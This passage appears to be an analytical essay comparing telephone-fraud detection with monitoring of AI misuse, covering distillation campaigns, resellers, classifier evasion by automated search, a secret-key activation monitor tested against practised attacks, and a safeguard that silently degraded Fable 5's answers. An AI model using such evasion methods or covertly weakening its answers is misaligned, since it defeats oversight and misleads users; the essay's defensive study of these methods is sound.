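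Anthropic's September report describes further campaigns. Dividing the exchanges evenly among the accounts gives a rough idea of how busy each account was.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Peak day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu | Ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
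| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

A usage threshold might catch Alibaba's accounts, but it could also flag honest programmers, whose AI agents can make hundreds of requests a day too. It would miss accounts that make only six requests a day, although Alibaba would have needed about 500,000 of them to collect 3 million exchanges a day. A threshold can therefore make distillation slower or more expensive without identifying it, just as detection limited the traffic of SIM boxes that imitated ordinary customers.

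Banning a pool of accounts may not stop the traffic for long. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second one. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July.

The September totals for five companies add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February figure. The reports cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic strengthened its detection in between, so the increase doesn't show that distillation grew twelvefold.

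The campaigns could also change quickly. Anthropic reported in February that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Another company tested over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Persistent automated search has also defeated fixed classifiers.

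Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can ban them together, and it can require users to verify their identity. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the outputs less useful for training. This makes each account less valuable, much as a lower termination fee makes a SIM card less profitable. Moonshot and DeepSeek still found a way to recover the full reasoning, and Anthropic is adding further protections.

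### How much distillation explains

OpenAI has complained of distillation too, as Anthropic has. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs.

It is harder to establish how much distillation has helped the Chinese companies. According to Just Security, engineering alone doesn't explain China's apparent gains in efficiency. Anthropic goes further and argues that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. But Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on their access to advanced chips.

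The number of exchanges measures how much material a company collected, not how much its model improved. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes a large effect plausible, but the Chinese companies also had their own data, researchers and training methods. To separate the effects, somebody would have to train the same model with and without the collected exchanges.

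### What resellers hide

A reseller buys or steals access to a model and sells it on, so the developer sees the reseller's account instead of the customer's. One reseller's account sent tens of thousands of messages to Claude within days on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used Claude to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block this work, which focused on weakening the virus. A developer would struggle to build a useful customer profile from an account that mixes so many people's requests.

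Sharing also makes it harder to tell which company is behind a campaign. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that didn't disclose the connection, and Anthropic believes the reseller was meant to harvest its customers' exchanges. SenseTime bought transcripts that other services had recorded, so it didn't need access to Claude for that material.

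Customers may not know which model they are using. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data about one person, believing Moonshot's Kimi model would analyse it. A developer that finds a forwarded request could therefore misidentify both who made it and which service they chose.

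Some resellers deceive their own customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but supplied a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

### Moving to a less protected model

Several cases show displacement more directly than AT&T's records could, because investigators saw users change models and sometimes learned why. Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Anthropic's Fable model, but the model's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

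A researcher working on avian influenza used Claude for several weeks, but Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. This displacement to weaker models was partly a success for Anthropic, because the user ended up with a less capable assistant.

A user can escape monitoring altogether by switching to an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can't see the requests sent to that copy, ban its user or withdraw it.

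In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended Claude's engineering help, but it did not affect the finished system, which was already in use and runs on local models.

Some people who could use open-weight models still use monitored services. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, both probably Chinese, that evaded the company's location restrictions to use ChatGPT. China's strategy for such operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines, and OpenAI couldn't determine why these groups chose an American service instead. They may have found it better or more convenient. Anyone who followed the strategy fully would not appear in OpenAI's records, so threat reports can't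 show how many people have switched to open-weight models.

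## Which lessons from telephone fraud apply to AI misuse

A lesson from telephone fraud applies to AI only if the conditions that made it true for telephones also hold for AI models. We call a lesson supported if there is direct evidence for it from AI systems, plausible if its conditions seem to hold but nobody has tested it properly, and doubtful if an important condition fails.

### Learning a limit from its enforcement

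AT&T's researchers believed that fraudsters could work out a usage limit because the same limit applied to every line, they learned something about it from each block, and they could easily get another line. Similar conditions hold for AI misuse. A developer generally runs the same classifier on everyone's requests, a refusal arrives within seconds, and many accounts cost little or nothing.

This lesson is supported, with better evidence for AI than there ever was for telephones. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built an automated attack that defeated Anthropic's classifiers using only feedback on whether the system blocked each request.

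Getting past a text classifier takes far more attempts than finding a usage limit. A fraudster looking for a limit on minutes searches a single range of numbers, but a request can vary in countless ways, and most attempts to evade the classifier fail. UK AISI found its attack hard to stop in any single exchange, but searching for it triggered many flags, which suggests that developers should also monitor requests in batches.

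Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 blocked requests to find a method that works. If the developer suspends each account after 20 blocks, the attacker needs 500 accounts. A run of blocked requests is therefore worth investigating even if none of them got through. OpenAI already responds to such runs. After an account sends many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily apply extra checks to everything that account sends to certain models.

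### A monitor with a secret key

If a developer monitors a model with a publicly available classifier, attackers can download a copy and test attacks on it in private until one gets through, without probing the real monitor. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that depends on a secret key, so that a copy with another key behaves differently.

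The key generates a random direction in the space of the model's activations. The researchers then train the model so that its activations point towards this direction when it gives a harmful reply, and away from it when the reply is harmless. To check a reply, the monitor calculates

similarity = (*h* · *w*) / (|*h*| × |*w*|)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the secret direction, and |*h*| and |*w*| are their lengths. The result is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite ways, and about zero if they are unrelated. The monitor averages this over the reply and raises an alert if the average is high enough. With thousands of activations, two random directions are almost always close to unrelated, so practising against one key should reveal little about another.

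Aremu and colleagues tested this on a small open-weight model, with each monitor set to flag 1% of harmless replies. An attack program searched for prompts that produced harmful replies. A second version also practised against a substitute for the monitor.

| Monitor | Harmful replies missed, no practice | Harmful replies missed, after practice |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard (public text classifier) | 90% | 85% |
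| Qwen3Guard (public text classifier) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary activation probe | 75% | 93% |
| Probe with a secret key | 68% | 37% |

Practice helped against the ordinary probe, presumably because two probes trained for the same purpose detect similar patterns, but it didn't help against the secret key. The fall from 68% to 37% is harder to explain, because useless practice shouldn't make an attack worse. The two sets of prompts may differ in some other way. Practising against four keys at once didn't help either. Of the 16 prompts that evaded all four, six (38%) also evaded a fifth, but with so few prompts the true figure could be anywhere from 18% to 61%.

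Even at its best, the keyed monitor missed more than a third of harmful replies, and the extra training lowered the model's scores on standard tests by up to 2.2 percentage points. A bigger limitation is that the attackers in the experiment never learned which replies the real monitor had flagged. If the developer blocked every flagged reply, attackers could search against the real key, as they would against any other classifier. The developer would then have to retrain the model with a new key. Randomised monitoring is therefore a plausible defence, but mainly for a developer willing to record alerts without visibly reacting to them.

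### Watching without acting

Staying silent hides the limit and gives investigators time to find linked accounts, but the harm continues in the meantime. AT&T faced a similar choice between letting a fraud continue and cutting off a business that needed its telephones. Becker and colleagues thought that usually only a person could balance the two risks well.

A cloned phone lost the operator roughly the same amount of money each day, so the cost of waiting was fairly predictable. Distillation is similar, because each extra day gives the competitor roughly another day's worth of answers. A developer might reasonably watch a pool of accounts for a few days so it can ban them all at once.

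Other misuse happens too quickly for delayed enforcement. In the simulated conversations from Pramod and colleagues, the median span from an agent's first harmful step to completing the task was ten messages when the user had split up the task, and only two when an outsider had hidden an instruction. Nobody can recall stolen data once the agent has sent it. Delayed enforcement is therefore plausible against slow, high-volume misuse but doubtful where one reply can do serious damage. A developer can also block the harmful reply immediately and ban the account later. The attacker still learns something from the block, but not which other accounts the developer has linked to that account.

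In June 2026 Anthropic tried another kind of silent enforcement. When Fable 5's safeguards detected work on developing frontier language models, the model still answered, but Anthropic made it less effective. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that these safeguards, unlike those for cybersecurity, biology and distillation, would be invisible to users. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

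Fortune (2026) reports that critics felt a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Researchers also worried that hidden interference would distort their tests of the model. Anthropic soon apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison, and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead. However, WinBuzzer (2026) notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe and may produce more false alarms until the classifiers improve.

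The 0.03% figure understates the harm to honest users. Unlike a telephone customer, who could tell whether a call had connected, someone who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the safeguard caused it, and so has reason to suspect it after every poor answer on the subject.

OpenAI has also become more open about its checks. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on the company's forum, a user quotes OpenAI as planning to notify people whose requests its cyber checks had rerouted. OpenAI now shows a message when an extra check runs and lets the user choose whether to retry with a less capable model.

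### Histories across conversations and accounts

Telephone companies learned more about fraud from an account's history than from any single call. AI companies can likewise learn more about misuse from an account's history than from any single conversation, because users can split a harmful task across several conversations.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested this with two harmful projects, a phishing kit and a firebomb. They gave nine models the steps all at once, one at a time in a single conversation, or each in a new conversation. An attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half of what the project required. The average success rates were 18.7%, 26% and 37.4% respectively, though splitting the task made no meaningful difference for two of the models. Investigators also found the distillation campaigns by comparing accounts, so the value of histories is well supported.

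Isak and Dressman propose keeping such a history as a permanent checklist, which records whether a user has ever obtained each component of a known attack, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends email. The system raises an alert once the user has enough components for any one attack. If the threshold is three, a user who obtains one component of an attack each month triggers an alert in the third month, however much harmless conversation comes in between. AT&T's moving averages would work poorly here, because old activity fades from them, and a patient user can wait for this.

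This permanence could also cause false alarms. A web developer who builds login pages and newsletters for clients might tick several of the same boxes over a year. The checklist also covers only attacks that somebody has thought to list.

A more serious weakness is that Isak and Dressman assume the attacker uses only one account. AT&T could recognise returning debtors because they kept calling the same friends and relatives. AI users have no such contacts, so investigators have to rely on payment details, timing and the form of the requests, which are probably easier to change. It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that developers can recognise returning abusers as reliably as AT&T recognised returning debtors.

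Keeping histories also raises a larger privacy problem for AI than it did for telephones. AT&T's lists showed whom people called, while conversations with a model can include medical worries, legal trouble and unpublished research. To use Fable 5, people must let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. A monitor limited to 30 days of history would miss a user who obtains one component a month. A developer could delete the text and keep only the checklist. This would reveal less about each person, but the checklist would be harder to verify if the person disputed it.

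Some organisations arrange for OpenAI not to retain their data. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company can still limit their access after repeated suspicious activity, and that it also applies extra checks to their individual requests. Those checks are weakest when a user splits a task across several requests.

### What imitation costs

In the 2024 simulation, SIM boxes that fully imitated ordinary customers had to reject most of the calls they received. This was expensive because the fraudsters earned money from each call, and ordinary customers make few calls. Similarly, a competitor distilling a model wants millions of answers, but each account that looks ordinary can supply only a few. Imitating ordinary customers would therefore plausibly make distillation expensive too, although nobody has published what the accounts cost.

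Someone who wants one dangerous answer has no such volume to lose, but disguising the request might make the answer worse, because a heavily disguised request can confuse the model. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found widespread evidence of this effect. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it again in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, using 28 ways of getting round safeguards and five tests of biology and scientific reasoning.

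The weakest model Zhu and colleagues tested, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its score. Opus 4.6, set to reason as long as possible, lost only 7.7%, and the most effective attack against its safeguards lowered its score by just 2%. In a preliminary test of a longer agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training lost about 40%, so disguise may still hinder extended work. But Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this, and it is doubtful that disguise hinders misuse much when the model gives only a single answer.

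### Labels that never arrive

In the simple model of detection decay, getting labels sooner helped more than retraining sooner. The model assumes that labels eventually arrive, as they usually did for telephone companies when a customer disputed or failed to pay a bill.

An AI developer has no equivalent of the phone bill that can alert a customer to fraud. The person misusing the model won't complain, and someone who loses money to a phishing email may never learn that a model wrote it. A bank or the police may confirm a crime without connecting it to an account at an AI company.

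Generated examples can replace missing labelled ones only for known kinds of misuse. If nobody has recognised a kind of misuse, labels for it may never arrive, and retraining every night on the same incomplete labels won't help. The lesson is plausible and may even understate the problem, but testing it requires measurements from a deployed monitor.

Random audits could supply some of the missing labels, but they would be expensive and would intrude on users' privacy. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million conversations a day, the monitor missed about 60 harmful ones. Reviewers who read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations a day would find a missed case about once every five months, after reading more than 150,000 harmless conversations. Another AI model could read many more, but might miss the same things as the monitor.

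Outside reports are therefore especially valuable. A bank, a victim or another developer may notice the harm first, and the developer can then search its records for the account responsible, if it has kept them.

### Changing the detector or changing the model

AT&T's researchers preferred many small detectors that they could add or remove quickly. Becker and colleagues compare this with spam filtering, where hundreds of rules each detect one trick and programmers write another whenever spammers evade the old ones.

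A rule can catch a new trick if the trick has a recognisable feature. Some AI misuse has one, such as the Bangladeshi propagandist's fixed batches of headlines and stories. But a call record has only a few fields, while a user can word the same request in many ways, so a rule about wording may fail as soon as the user rephrases the request.

Anthropic and Google both got better results by pairing a probe with a text classifier, which supports combining different detectors. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that both companies now use such pairs. But those results don't test whether a developer can keep up with abusers by regularly replacing its detectors, so the full lesson is only plausible.

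Replacement is at least becoming easier. Kramár and colleagues used an automated search to find a new probe design that outperformed the standard ones. In one test, running the probe from Alfano and colleagues on an additional processor slowed the model's output by only 0.6%.

False alarms limit how many detectors a developer can add. If 100 independent detectors each flag 0.1% of harmless conversations, together they flag 9.5%. The developer therefore has to combine the detectors' scores or retire some detectors, even though abusers may later return to the methods those detectors caught.

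Developers can also change the model itself, an option with no close telephone counterpart. AT&T could make calls to Yemen harder to steal, but it couldn't make stolen calls worse without also making honest ones worse. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, send those requests to a weaker model, or remove dangerous material from the training data. *AI Safety at the Frontier* mentions research that improved this last method by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents. Monitoring matters less if the model can't give the dangerous answer, but defenders may need the same knowledge. The nearest telephone equivalent to changing the model is probably cutting termination fees, which reduced the reward for fraud without identifying any fraudsters.

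### Identity checks and genuine accounts

As mobile operators tightened their identity checks, fraudsters went from inventing identities to copying existing ones, and many then switched to opening accounts under false names. They could do this because identities that passed the checks were still easy to get.

AI companies are now introducing similar checks. Anthropic began to verify some users' identities for access to certain capabilities, according to a copy of one of its help pages in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes an invitation-only programme that offers security researchers more capable or permissive models.

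Abusers already use stolen keys and resellers' accounts, so stricter checks could plausibly push more of them towards genuine accounts. Nobody has published figures from before and after such a check that would show this shift.

A developer can prepare by limiting what a thief can do with a stolen identity. OpenAI ties each approval to a particular person or service, project and model, and requires separate approval for its specialist cyber models. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a customer must also list the internet addresses its requests will come from. A thief who has only the customer's key would also need to get into the customer's network. Like radio fingerprinting, the address list links the identity to something harder to copy.

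### Abuse that moves to another company

Becker and colleagues reported that fraud moved to AT&T's competitors but gave no figures. Similar moves have been documented in AI, including Zhipu's switch to models whose safeguards its employees considered weaker. The lesson therefore applies to some abusers, but nobody knows what share of them switch.

When some models have much weaker safeguards than others, abusers have a reason to switch to them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests at UK AISI, Davies (2025) reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies also reported that the time needed to get past some models' safeguards had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, so a developer that didn't make similar improvements could quickly become the easier target.

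Displacing misusers to another AI model can still prevent harm, because a weaker model may not be able to do the job. Telephone carriers lack this advantage, since a stolen call reaches the same person whichever carrier handles it. The advantage may not last for AI developers, however. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an experiment in which researchers trained open-weight models on harmless answers from a protected model. The training closed up to 71% of the gap in harmful capability between the open-weight models and the protected one, so a developer could block every harmful request and still help make an unmonitored model more dangerous.

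Developers can reduce displacement by sharing information, as telephone operators did with their lists of bad applicants. Anthropic and OpenAI have already used each other's findings to identify abusers. But if several companies automatically ban everyone on a shared list, one company's mistake can cut a person off from all of them. Conversations are also much more sensitive than a record of an unpaid telephone bill. And a company may not want to reveal its customers or detection methods to a competitor. Sharing the format of suspicious requests, or the addresses of known proxy services, would avoid some of these problems, especially if each company investigated for itself before banning anyone.

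### Tolerable losses and single failures

A telephone operator could decide how much fraud to tolerate because most losses were small sums of its own money. Similarly, an AI developer can compare the cost of some misuse, such as spam or distillation, with the cost of preventing it, although much of the harm from spam falls on other people.

For help with a biological weapon or an attack on a hospital, an average is the wrong measure. If a monitor has recall *r* and attackers make *n* independent attempts, then

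chance that at least one attempt gets through = 1 − *r*^*n*

With a recall of 99%, the chance of missing at least one of 100 attempts is 63%. A telephone company with the same recall would lose about 1% of the money at stake. The calculation leaves out that the developer may ban an attacker after the first alert, and that a dangerous answer usually isn't enough to cause a disaster without materials and skill. Even so, it is doubtful that a developer can aim for a tolerable average loss for the most severe kinds of misuse.

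Governments may not judge safeguards by their average performance either. Aremu and colleagues recount that the US government directed Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after its release, in response to one report of a possible way around its safeguards.

For severe misuse, a developer therefore needs to know whether a determined attacker can get through at all. Red-teaming is a better way to find this out than measuring average recall. The developer also needs several barriers that don't all fail in the same way, and may have to accept many more false alarms than it would for spam.

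### Wrongful blocks and bans

Those false alarms mainly affect people doing legitimate work that resembles misuse, such as defensive security. An AT&T analyst could often settle a doubtful case by calling the customer, but an AI developer that asks a user about a suspicious request may get a convincing lie.

Anthropic says it is trying to reduce the false alarms from Fable's safeguards, and OpenAI warns that its checks may flag legitimate security research. If a business customer of OpenAI doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier, one user's suspicious activity can cut off the whole organisation for seven days. Customers who want access back sooner have to contact OpenAI.

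Anthropic also publishes figures on bans. The table combines its current transparency page, Anthropic (2026), with the January edition, Anthropic (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

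Bans rose almost eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. This could mean Anthropic made more mistakes per ban, reviewed appeals more generously, or both. The figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't measure the accuracy of any one monitor.

They also leave the number of wrongful bans very uncertain. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If the share of wrongful bans were the same among all 11.4 million bans as among those appealed, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably much too high, because someone who runs thousands of fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But some innocent people don't appeal either. Anthropic could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed. If 20 bans in a sample of 1,000 turned out to be wrong, that would suggest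 about 220,000 wrongful bans among the 11 million without an appeal.
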